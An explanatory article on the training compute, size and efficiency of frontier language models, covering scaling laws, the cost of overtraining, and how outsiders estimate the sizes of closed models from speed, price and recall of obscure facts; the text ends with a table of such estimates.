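# Model size and algorithmic efficiency in frontier language models: are the largest closed models inefficient, and what do open-weight models show?

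## What do size and efficiency mean for a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text using billions of stored numbers, which its developer sets by training. The count of those numbers is the model's size. Some developers publish the size and let anyone download the model, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the sizes of their leading models secret. The best downloadable models now score close to the best closed ones, and people disagree on whether this shows closed models waste computing power.

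The gap between the best open-weight and closed models is small on general tests. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about new models, noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, found that the best downloadable models were on average four months behind the best closed ones from January to May 2026. In July, Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects put the lag at three to five months, down from a debated six to nine. The gap is wider for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

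Some buyers consider frontier models wasteful because of their price. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, likens using frontier AI for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods" and says that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks. The price of using a model doesn't show how much computing the developer used to train it or how many parameters it has, and a model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

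### Parameters, tokens and training

The stored numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. The model processes text as tokens, which are often parts of words. In training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model would have given a higher probability to the token that did come next.

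The loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 2.30 if it was one tenth, and zero if it was one. Researchers average this over many tokens and call the result the cross-entropy loss.

A larger model usually reaches a lower loss, but the gain per added parameter shrinks. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that each doubling of the parameter count lowered the loss by about 5 percent, as long as training text was not the limit. On such a curve, a model twice the size of its rival will be only a little better even if its developer has made no mistake, so a small lead is weak evidence of waste.

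Training starts with a long stage called pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of general text. Developers then fine-tune the model on example answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists the hours of graphics processor (GPU) time used for each stage. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU hours, a stage that taught the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took 5,000.

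DeepSeek-V3 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its parameters, run it on their own machines and modify it, whether or not the developer also publishes the training text and code. A closed model is available only through a service that its developer or a partner runs. Anyone with an open-weight model's file can check the model's size by counting its parameters. Dawn's *China's Moonshot unveils world's 'largest' open AI model, Kimi K3* reports Moonshot's figure of 2.8 trillion parameters for Kimi K3, which can be checked this way. The file does not record how many tokens the developer used in training, however, so outsiders have to rely on the developer for information about training compute.

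### Counting the arithmetic

Compute here means a number of arithmetic operations. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Two rules of thumb give the compute of a language model from its size:

- training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters, for each token

Inference means running a trained model. Active parameters are the parameters a model uses to process one token. In the models Kaplan and colleagues trained, every parameter was active for every token. Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, so only a fraction of their parameters are active for each token.

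The factor of 2 reflects the two operations the model performs per token for each active parameter. It multiplies the parameter by an incoming value, then adds the product to a running sum.

Training needs this forward pass and also a backward pass, which works back through the network to calculate how changing each parameter would change the loss. At each layer, this takes two calculations, each about as large as the forward one. One finds the effect of the layer's parameters on the loss, and the other finds the effect of the layer's inputs, which the program needs to continue to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore takes about 4 operations per parameter, and the two passes together take about 6. Kaplan and colleagues used these factors in 2020, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) still counts 2 operations per parameter for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass.

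DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and its pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

the same figure that Epoch AI lists for the model. Spread over the 2.664 million GPU hours of pre-training, it comes to about 340 trillion operations per second for each processor. The hardware can reach that rate, so the reported size, token count and hours fit together.

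If all 671 billion parameters were active for every token, the same formula would give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 18 times as much. It is easy to use this published total by mistake instead of the active parameter count. DeepSeek-V3's training compute would then seem close to that of GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure it marks as speculative.

Running DeepSeek-V3 takes 2 × 37 billion, or 74 billion, FLOP per token. Training takes three times as much compute per token as inference, so the model has to process about 44 trillion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on, before inference has used as much compute as pre-training.

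Both rules omit some computation, including the work of relating each token to the earlier ones in the text. In the standard design that Kaplan and colleagues analysed, the ratio of this work to the 2 operations per parameter that the rule counts is the length of the text in tokens divided by 12 times the model's width (the number of values the model carries for each token from layer to layer). For a width of 8,192 and a text of 1,024 tokens, the ratio is about 1 percent. At the same width, with a million tokens of text, which Kimi K3 accepts, the extra work would be about ten times what the rule counts, unless the model's design avoids part of it. The rules therefore work well for pre-training on short passages but can greatly underestimate the computation for long documents.

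Reinforcement learning also adds compute that the simple formula leaves out. The model has to write its answers before it can learn from them, which adds 2 operations per active parameter per token to the usual 6. Writing answers that the training program then discards also takes compute. This hardly matters for DeepSeek-V3, since everything after pre-training and the context-lengthening stage took under 0.2 percent of the GPU hours. For a model with a long reinforcement-learning stage, the pre-training figure of 6 × parameters × tokens is only a lower bound on total training compute.

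### Four kinds of efficiency

An efficient model gives much capability for little of something, and people who argue about efficiency often have different things in mind.

By algorithmic efficiency, researchers usually mean capability per unit of training compute. If two developers reach the same capability, the one that used fewer operations in training is more efficient. This efficiency depends on the developer's methods and data, and it most directly affects how many organisations could train a capable model.

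Capability per parameter matters to anyone who has to store the model. All of the parameters must be in memory, including those not used for a given token, so the total count determines how much hardware a user needs. Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. According to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, even the most compact version needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 processors.

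Capability per unit of inference compute depends on the number of active parameters and on how many tokens the model writes per task. A small model that works through a problem at length can use more compute per task than a large model that answers briefly.

Customers see capability per dollar, which depends on the price of hardware, electricity and staff, and on the developer's profit or loss. Willison lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. These prices are poor evidence of size, because a developer can sell a small model at a high margin or a large one at a loss.

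Dollar figures for training need similar care. The well-known $5.576 million figure for DeepSeek-V3 is 2.788 million GPU hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. DeepSeek states that this figure excludes earlier research and trial runs.

The result of comparing two models can depend on the measure. Suppose, for example, that two models reach the same test scores and need the same number of tokens for an answer.

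| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 20 billion | 300 billion |
| Active parameters | 20 billion | 30 billion |
| Training tokens | 40 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Training compute | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Inference compute per token | 40 billion FLOP | 60 billion FLOP |
| Price per million tokens | $2 | $1 |

Model A is more efficient per parameter and per unit of inference compute. Model B needed well under half the training compute and costs its users half as much, perhaps because its developer accepts a lower profit margin. Which model uses less compute overall depends on how much people use them. Model A saves 20 billion FLOP per token, so these savings offset its extra training compute after about 150 trillion tokens. But if Model A needed three times as many tokens per answer, each answer would take twice as much compute as one from Model B.

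Amazon's figures for Ergo show the same spread in a real case. Mint reports that Amazon estimates Ergo has 19.6 times the compute efficiency of Kimi K2 Base on computer code that Amazon had kept out of training. Amazon also reports that Ergo completes a software task for $1.41 on average, 11 percent less than the $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and in 14.3 minutes against 21.7. The efficiency and price gaps can both be right because they measure different things against different models, and Kimi K2 came out in July 2025. Amazon made all of these measurements itself.

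### A common scale for capability

Each of these measures also needs a capability score, and different tests give conflicting scores. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo beats Claude Opus 5.5 by 74.2 to 71.3 on DeepSWE, a coding test, but loses by 65.4 to 85.3 on Amazon's own held-out software tasks. Dividing capability by compute can therefore give very different answers depending on the test.

Many comparisons therefore use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines scores from 41 tests into one number per model, and it estimates each test's difficulty from the results of models that took several of the tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150.

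A one-point difference in ECI doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in percentage score, because scores rise faster with ECI on some tests than on others. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, Epoch AI's formula predicts a score of 72 percent for a model with an ECI of 150 and about 33 percent for one at 142. On WeirdML, a test of equal difficulty where scores rise more slowly, it predicts 59 and about 43 percent for the same two models.

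Eight points was also the average gap between the best open-weight and the best closed models in the first five months of 2026. The top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so eight points is about seven months of progress. The four-month lag is shorter because Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one once the difference is within statistical error. If the open-weight model's estimated score must be higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI says even this may understate the gap, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers do not always release their strongest models.

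ECI does not include size or compute, so measuring efficiency with it requires a separate compute figure, which for closed models is often a guess. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, an ECI of 148 and estimates its training compute at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is nearly the same capability as GPT-5 for about one eleventh of the compute, based on the speculative estimate for GPT-5. However, GPT-5 came out more than five months earlier, and an error in its compute estimate would change the ratio by the same factor.

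## How large should a model be for a given budget?

Training compute depends on the product of model size and the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on fewer tokens or a smaller model on more. Researchers look for the combination that gives the lowest loss by training many small models and extending the trend to larger ones. They call the resulting formulas scaling laws. The best size changes if the developer also counts the compute for running the model, or if good training text is scarce.

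### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should use extra compute mostly for making models larger. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The large models of the next two years fit this advice. OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and DeepMind trained the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on about 300 billion tokens each, fewer than two tokens per parameter.

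Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded instead that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same training compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0 percent for Gopher. It also took about a quarter as much compute to run as Gopher.

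Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it during a run, and a model reaches its best loss only if the rate is low by the end. Kaplan's team used one schedule for every run and measured losses partway through, when the rate was still high, so short runs looked worse than they should have. Most of their models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviews later work on the discrepancy and confirms Hoffmann's result.

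### The loss formula

Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss of a trained model with this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five values are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs.

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because even the best possible guess about the next token will often be wrong. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters to capture the patterns in the text, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on too few tokens. These two terms shrink as N and D grow, but never reach zero.

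The constants in the original paper were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from a chart in the paper and fitted the formula again. They found that Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding in the published values made the errors worse. Their version is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

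With these exponents, doubling the parameters cuts the second term by 21 percent, and doubling the tokens cuts the third by 22 percent. For a model with 289 billion parameters trained on 5.77 trillion tokens, the three terms are 1.817, 0.050 and 0.045. The first term, which no developer can reduce, makes up nearly all of the loss, and model size and data affect only the remaining 0.095.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

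The best split follows from a small trade. Suppose a developer makes the model 1 percent smaller and trains it on 1 percent more tokens, which leaves training compute unchanged. The size term then grows by about α percent and the data term shrinks by about β percent. The trade is worth making as long as the second change is larger than the first, so the loss is lowest where the two are equal:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

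Combining this with the rule that training compute C is 6 × N × D gives the best number of parameters:

N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

With the re-estimated constants, the exponent on compute is 0.51, so parameters and tokens both grow roughly with the square root of compute. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the formula gives 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. The usual rule of thumb rounds this to 20. Hoffmann's own constants would give about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicts with the design of Chinchilla and with the two other methods in the same paper. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) reports that 20 tokens per parameter is also close to optimal on a different dataset.

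If D is 20 × N, then C is 120 × N². For a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP:

N = √(10²⁵ / 120) ≈ 289 billion parameters

D = 20 × N ≈ 5.8 trillion tokens

Hoffmann's table of projections has almost the same entry, with 280 billion parameters, 5.9 trillion tokens and 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These figures are for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Mixture-of-experts models need their own scaling laws.

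Training a model that is half or twice the optimal size raises the loss only slightly. At 10²⁵ FLOP, a model half the optimal size, trained on twice the tokens, has a predicted loss only 0.003 (0.15 percent) higher. Removing that difference would take about a quarter more compute, because returns diminish steeply at this scale. A developer could therefore waste a lot of compute on a badly sized model, and nobody could tell from its test scores.

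### Adding the cost of use

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. Larger models also cost more to run, so a developer who expects many users has a reason to train a smaller one. Training it on more tokens than is compute-optimal, which researchers call overtraining, can make up for the smaller size.

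Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned this into a calculation. They fixed the loss that the model must reach and searched for the size with the lowest total compute,

6 × N × training tokens + 2 × N × served tokens.

"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" gives the example of a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer would achieve the same quality and reduce the total compute for training and inference by 17 percent.

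The same method works for the model with 289 billion parameters. Halving it raises the size term by 0.0136, from 0.0498 to 0.0634. To keep the loss the same, the data term has to fall by that amount, from 0.0448 to 0.0312. That takes 2.68 times the tokens, or 15.5 trillion. With half the parameters and 2.68 times the tokens, training compute is 1.34 times as high, an extra 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The smaller model then saves 289 billion operations on every token it serves. Dividing the extra training compute by this saving gives about 12 trillion served tokens, after which the smaller model has used less compute overall. A service that handles 100 billion tokens a day would serve that many in four months.

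The table compares models with the same predicted loss, using the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Total after 12 trillion served tokens | Total after 100 trillion served tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 144 billion | 15.5 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
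| 118 billion | 24 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 72 billion | 140 trillion | 6.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

For 100 trillion served tokens, the best size is about 118 billion parameters, and the total is 40 percent lower than for the compute-optimal model. Shrinking the model further quickly raises the total. Below about 46 billion parameters, the size term alone is larger than the original model's size and data terms combined, so by this formula no amount of training text would be enough to match the original model.

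The break-even point depends on the formula's constants. With the re-estimated constants, the exact optimum at 10²⁵ FLOP is 312 billion parameters and 5.3 trillion tokens, or about 17 tokens per parameter rather than 20. Training a model half that size to the same loss takes 26 percent more compute, which is recovered after serving about 8 trillion tokens. With Hoffmann's original constants, halving the 289-billion-parameter model would reduce training compute by 13 percent, because that model is larger than the optimum under those constants.

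Measuring cost in money instead of operations can favour small models even more. During training, processors typically reach 40 to 60 percent of their top speed. When a model writes text, it produces one token at a time, and the processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Sardana and colleagues cite utilisation as low as 1 percent in this case. They calculate that a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model serving 2 trillion tokens would use only 1.3 percent more operations than the best alternative but would cost 36 percent more. If utilisation were 1 percent for writing and 50 percent for training, the break-even point in the example above would fall from 12 trillion tokens to about 240 billion written tokens. The 1 percent figure applies when the processors handle few requests at once, so the break-even point for a busy service would probably be between these two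 values.

Sardana's team tested overtraining on 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, training the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling, but constants fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios overstated the benefit of extra tokens at extreme ratios. The halved model in the example has 107 tokens per parameter, about the highest ratio in Hoffmann's data, so its estimate is fairly safe. The 72-billion-parameter model would have almost 2,000, and would probably need more training compute than the table shows.

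Open-weight developers now train well beyond the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open-weight models had grown by a factor of 3.1 each year since 2022, and that recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Larger models tend to stay closer to the Chinchilla ratio. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* lists 96 for Qwen2-72B and 26 for Nemotron-4 340B, both from June 2024. DeepSeek-V3 has 400 tokens per active parameter but only 22 per total parameter, so whether it counts as overtrained depends on which parameter count one uses.

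### Long answers and reinforcement learning

Reasoning models write long passages of working before they answer, which adds to the tokens served. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) gives the example of a model that writes ten reasoning tokens for each token the user sees. Such a model would have written 12 trillion tokens after showing its users only 1.1 trillion. Users also have to wait for the reasoning to finish, so a small model's higher speed matters more. Erdil considers this one of the reasons closed developers shrank their models after GPT-4.

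Reinforcement learning has a similar effect before the model has any users. Generating a token and learning from it together take about 8 operations per parameter, so halving the model's size saves about 4 operations per token for each parameter of the original model. In the 289-billion-parameter example, the savings over about 3 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning would offset the extra pre-training, provided the smaller model learns as much from each answer. Generating synthetic training text also takes less compute with a smaller model.

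Some developers have a model attempt the same problem many times and keep a correct answer. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) added these repeated attempts to the scaling laws. It measured the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k if each attempt succeeds with probability p. A smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute, so it does better if the extra attempts more than make up for its lower p.

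In experiments with equal budgets for training and inference, the best overtrained model beat the compute-optimal model on all eight tasks. An overtrained model with 37 million parameters could make 27 attempts at a problem in the time a compute-optimal model with 455 million made two. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the smaller model solved 49.9 percent of the problems and the larger one 27.3 percent. Overtrained models still did better after fine-tuning on three of the tasks, although the optimal amount of overtraining, according to the formula, was then somewhat lower.

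All of these models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. Counting a problem as solved when any attempt is correct also assumes that someone can pick out the correct attempt, which is realistic for code with good tests but much less so for an essay. Erdil expects the opposite result when inference budgets are large, because a small model may lose track of a long text or miss the patterns needed for a hard problem, however many tokens it writes. He offers no measurements, and Roberts's tasks were too easy to settle the question.

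Reinforcement learning doesn't remove the need for pre-training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), researchers stopped pre-training models of 20 million to 680 million parameters at different points and used the rest of a fixed compute budget for reinforcement learning. At the smaller budgets, using most of the compute for pre-training gave the best results. The additional reinforcement learning made possible by stopping earlier did not make up for starting with a weaker model.

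### Reasons to build a larger model

Overtraining requires a lot of text. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the rule of 20 already gives 2.9 trillion parameters and 58 trillion tokens, four times as many tokens as DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. A smaller model trained with the same compute would need even more. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pre-training compute grows fourfold each year while the text on the web grows by 3 percent.

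A developer who runs out of new text can train on the same text several times. The original formula treats a repeated token as equal to a new one, which is wrong after a few passes. The model begins to memorise the passages, and its loss on other text rises. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a fourth term to the formula for this overfitting. In its simplest form, it is

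P × R × N/U,

where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of extra passes and U is the number of unique tokens.

The penalty rises with the size of the model, but a larger model also uses up the compute budget in fewer passes, and in the fuller version of the formula each extra pass does more damage than the last. Beyond a certain budget, the best choice is therefore a larger model and fewer passes. Lovelace and colleagues tested this with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The original formula gave a model of 700 million parameters trained for ten passes, while theirs gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7, against 20.4 for the smaller one. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) The larger model also did better on 19 language tasks, though it would cost three times as much to run.

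Kim's team assumed unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of text. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The team then raised the weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and so limits memorisation, to about 30 times its usual value. With this change, the loss fell steadily with size, up to a model with 140 times as many parameters per token as under the Chinchilla rule. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the loss further. The team then trained a single small model to imitate eight of these models and kept 83 percent of the gain, so a developer may need the extra size only during training.

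Other recent papers make the same correction. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) treats the number of unique tokens as a limit separate from the number of tokens processed. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) counts each repeated token as a fraction of a fresh one and distinguishes between compute, data and model size as bottlenecks. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) gives data a price and finds that developers should buy less data and repeat it more as the price rises. This is compatible with Lovelace's advice to repeat less, because Lovelace assumes a fixed amount of text while Bryant lets the developer choose the amount. The experiments on language models by Lovelace and Kim used at most a few billion parameters, so it is unknown how strongly a shortage of text affects the best size for a frontier model.

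Some developers also want the best model their training budget allows and expect it to get little use, for instance because it will mainly produce training data for smaller models. They have little reason to overtrain, since serving costs hardly matter to them. A large closed model may therefore be sensible for a developer with abundant compute, limited text or a few demanding users, though it would be wasteful as a free chatbot for hundreds of millions of people.

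### Loss and capability

All of these laws predict loss, while users care about what a model can do. The two are closely related within a single series of models. Sardana's team found that average accuracy on a broad set of tests rose steadily as loss fell, in models trained on the same kind of text. Performance on individual tasks is less regular. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data and found that task performance followed a simple linear trend in only 39 percent of cases, and that small changes in the experimental setup could change the trend completely.

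The link between loss and capability also does not hold when the training text changes. According to work reviewed in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with equal loss have similar capabilities even if their sizes and designs differ, as long as they share the same pre-training data. Closed and open-weight developers each use their own mixture of text, so equal loss would not show that their models are equally capable.

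The constants also depend on the data. Besiroglu's team cites a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues in which better text lowered the best number of tokens per parameter and so favoured larger models. When Sardana's team fitted the formula to their own runs, they got exponents of 0.18 for size and 0.24 for data, well below Hoffmann's 0.34 and 0.28. The constants are uncertain even for a single dataset. Besiroglu's estimate of B is 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293. A developer can measure the right constants with small trial runs on its own data. Outsiders who apply the published constants to a closed model can roughly estimate its compute-optimal size, but they can't tell from the formula whether its developer chose a good size.

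## How large are the leading closed models?

Outsiders can only infer the sizes of the leading closed models. Researchers have tried to estimate them from a model's speed and price, how many obscure facts it can recall, and how well it has memorised famous texts.

### What developers have disclosed

According to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, GPT-4 was the first OpenAI model without a published parameter count. The usual figure of 1.8 trillion parameters comes from an unconfirmed report. Claims about how much models have grown or shrunk since 2023 often depend on this figure.

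In April 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the race for more parameters to the race for faster processor clock speeds, which had stalled. The comparison suggests that OpenAI did not plan to keep making its models larger, but Altman gave no numbers.

Developers may have a commercial reason for keeping model sizes secret. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, points out that anyone who knows a model's size can estimate what it costs to run. Without the size, outsiders also can't tell whether a model does well because of better algorithms, better data or more parameters.

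### Speed and price

For each token a model writes, the processors have to read all of its active parameters from memory. When a service handles few requests at once, this reading limits how fast the model can write for one user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes of active parameters

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the processors can read per second. Nvidia's H200 processor reads up to 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so a server with eight of them reads up to 38.4 trillion. If a model has 200 billion active parameters and stores each in one byte, the server has to read 200 billion bytes per token, and each user gets at most 192 tokens per second.

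An outsider can reverse this calculation. If a service on such a server writes 100 tokens per second, the model's active parameters take up at most 384 billion bytes, which is 384 billion parameters at one byte each or 768 billion at half a byte each. The limit doubles if the developer spreads the model over 16 processors. Some services also have a small model draft several tokens for the large model to check in one pass, which can raise the speed above the formula's limit.

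The formula includes only the active parameters, so a mixture-of-experts model could have a much larger total. In practice the total matters too, because a busy service processes many users' tokens in each batch. These tokens go to different sub-networks, so the processors must read a large part of the model at every step.

Batching also makes prices hard to interpret. The processors read the parameters once for the whole batch, so each extra user costs little. If an H200 costs $3 per hour, the server in the example costs $24 per hour. With a single user at 100 tokens per second, it produces 360,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of $67 per million. With 50 users, each at the same speed, the cost falls to $1.33 per million. At a price of $10 per million tokens, the developer would break even with about seven users and take in 7.5 times its hardware costs with 50. Outsiders don't know the batch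 size or the profit margin.

Erdil used a more detailed cost model of this kind in December 2024 to estimate the size of GPT-4o. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. It served the older GPT-4 Turbo at no more than about 55 tokens per second for $30, and charged $60 for the original GPT-4. Erdil concluded that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth the size of GPT-4, or around 200 billion parameters, and that this could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Erdil based the estimate on scaled-down versions of GPT-4's reported design. If GPT-4o uses a smaller fraction of its parameters for each token than GPT-4 did, it could have more parameters in total and still run at the same speed.

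The estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet depends even more on assumptions. Anthropic served it at about 60 tokens per second for $15 per million output tokens. Erdil calculated that a highly optimised service might have broken even at that speed and price with a model as large as the original GPT-4. He instead guessed 400 billion parameters because he assumed Anthropic charged well above cost and because the service hardly slowed down on texts of 100,000 tokens.

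If these figures and the report about GPT-4 are right, leading models shrank by nearly a factor of ten between early 2023 and late 2024. This is plausible because two open-weight models from the time, Mistral Large 2 with 123 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, did better on benchmarks than the original GPT-4. Developers also had good reason to build smaller models once serving users became a large part of their costs.

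Erdil did not expect the shrinking to continue. He gave an 80 percent chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60 percent chance that sizes would then grow by less than a factor of ten over three years. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes needed to check these forecasts. The largest open-weight models have grown, from 405 billion parameters for Llama 3.1 in 2024 to 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. Erdil estimated that the hardware available in 2024 could already have served a model with 100 trillion parameters, at 10 to 20 tokens per second and about $3,000 per million output tokens, though few customers would pay that much.

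A newer method estimates a model's size using the delay before its first token instead of its writing speed. During this delay the model processes the whole prompt, which takes longer if the model is larger. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines this delay with an estimate of the model's width. In tests on 32 open-weight models, its estimates came within 53 percent of the true parameter count for models with more than 3 billion parameters. The method is probably less accurate on closed services, since outsiders don't know what hardware they use or how long requests wait in a queue.

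### Recall of obscure facts

A model can't calculate the year a small town was founded the way it can calculate a sum, so it has to store such facts in its parameters. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites estimates that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A founding year within a range of 500 years takes about 9 bits, so the number of such facts a model can recall sets a minimum for its size.

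Li, the chief scientist of Pine AI, wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, with help from AI systems and public databases. An easy question is what the capital of Norway is, and one of the hardest is which country contains the mountain Tadekho Hill (Canada). Many of the harder questions require giving a named computer scientist's research field and one related paper, system, institution or co-author.

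Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six models of increasing size, from Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to a tier if that tier's model answered it correctly and the next smaller model did not. The seventh tier contains questions that none of the six could answer. A model's score is the average share of correct answers across the seven tiers.

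Li then fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(N)

Here N is the total number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points to the score. The line has an R² of 0.91, so size accounts for 91 percent of the variation in scores. Li found no sign that newer open-weight models score higher on these facts than older ones of the same size, so one line can be used for models of different ages.

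To estimate the size of a closed model, Li solves the equation for N. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 percent, so

log₁₀(N) = (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 ≈ 3.67

and N is about 4,700 billion, or 4.7 trillion. Small differences in the score matter a great deal here. Doubling a model's size raises its expected score by only 4.8 points, and a difference of eight points corresponds to a factor of 3.2 in size.

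Li tested the method by removing one open-weight model at a time, fitting the line to the others and estimating the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86 percent of the estimates were within a factor of three of the true size. Based on these results, Li gives each closed model a range, from the estimate divided by 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by 3.2, that should contain its true size in nine out of ten cases.

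| Model | Developer | Score | Estimated total parameters | 90 percent band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 76.5% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 75.1% | 1.6 trillion | 0.5–5.1 trillion |
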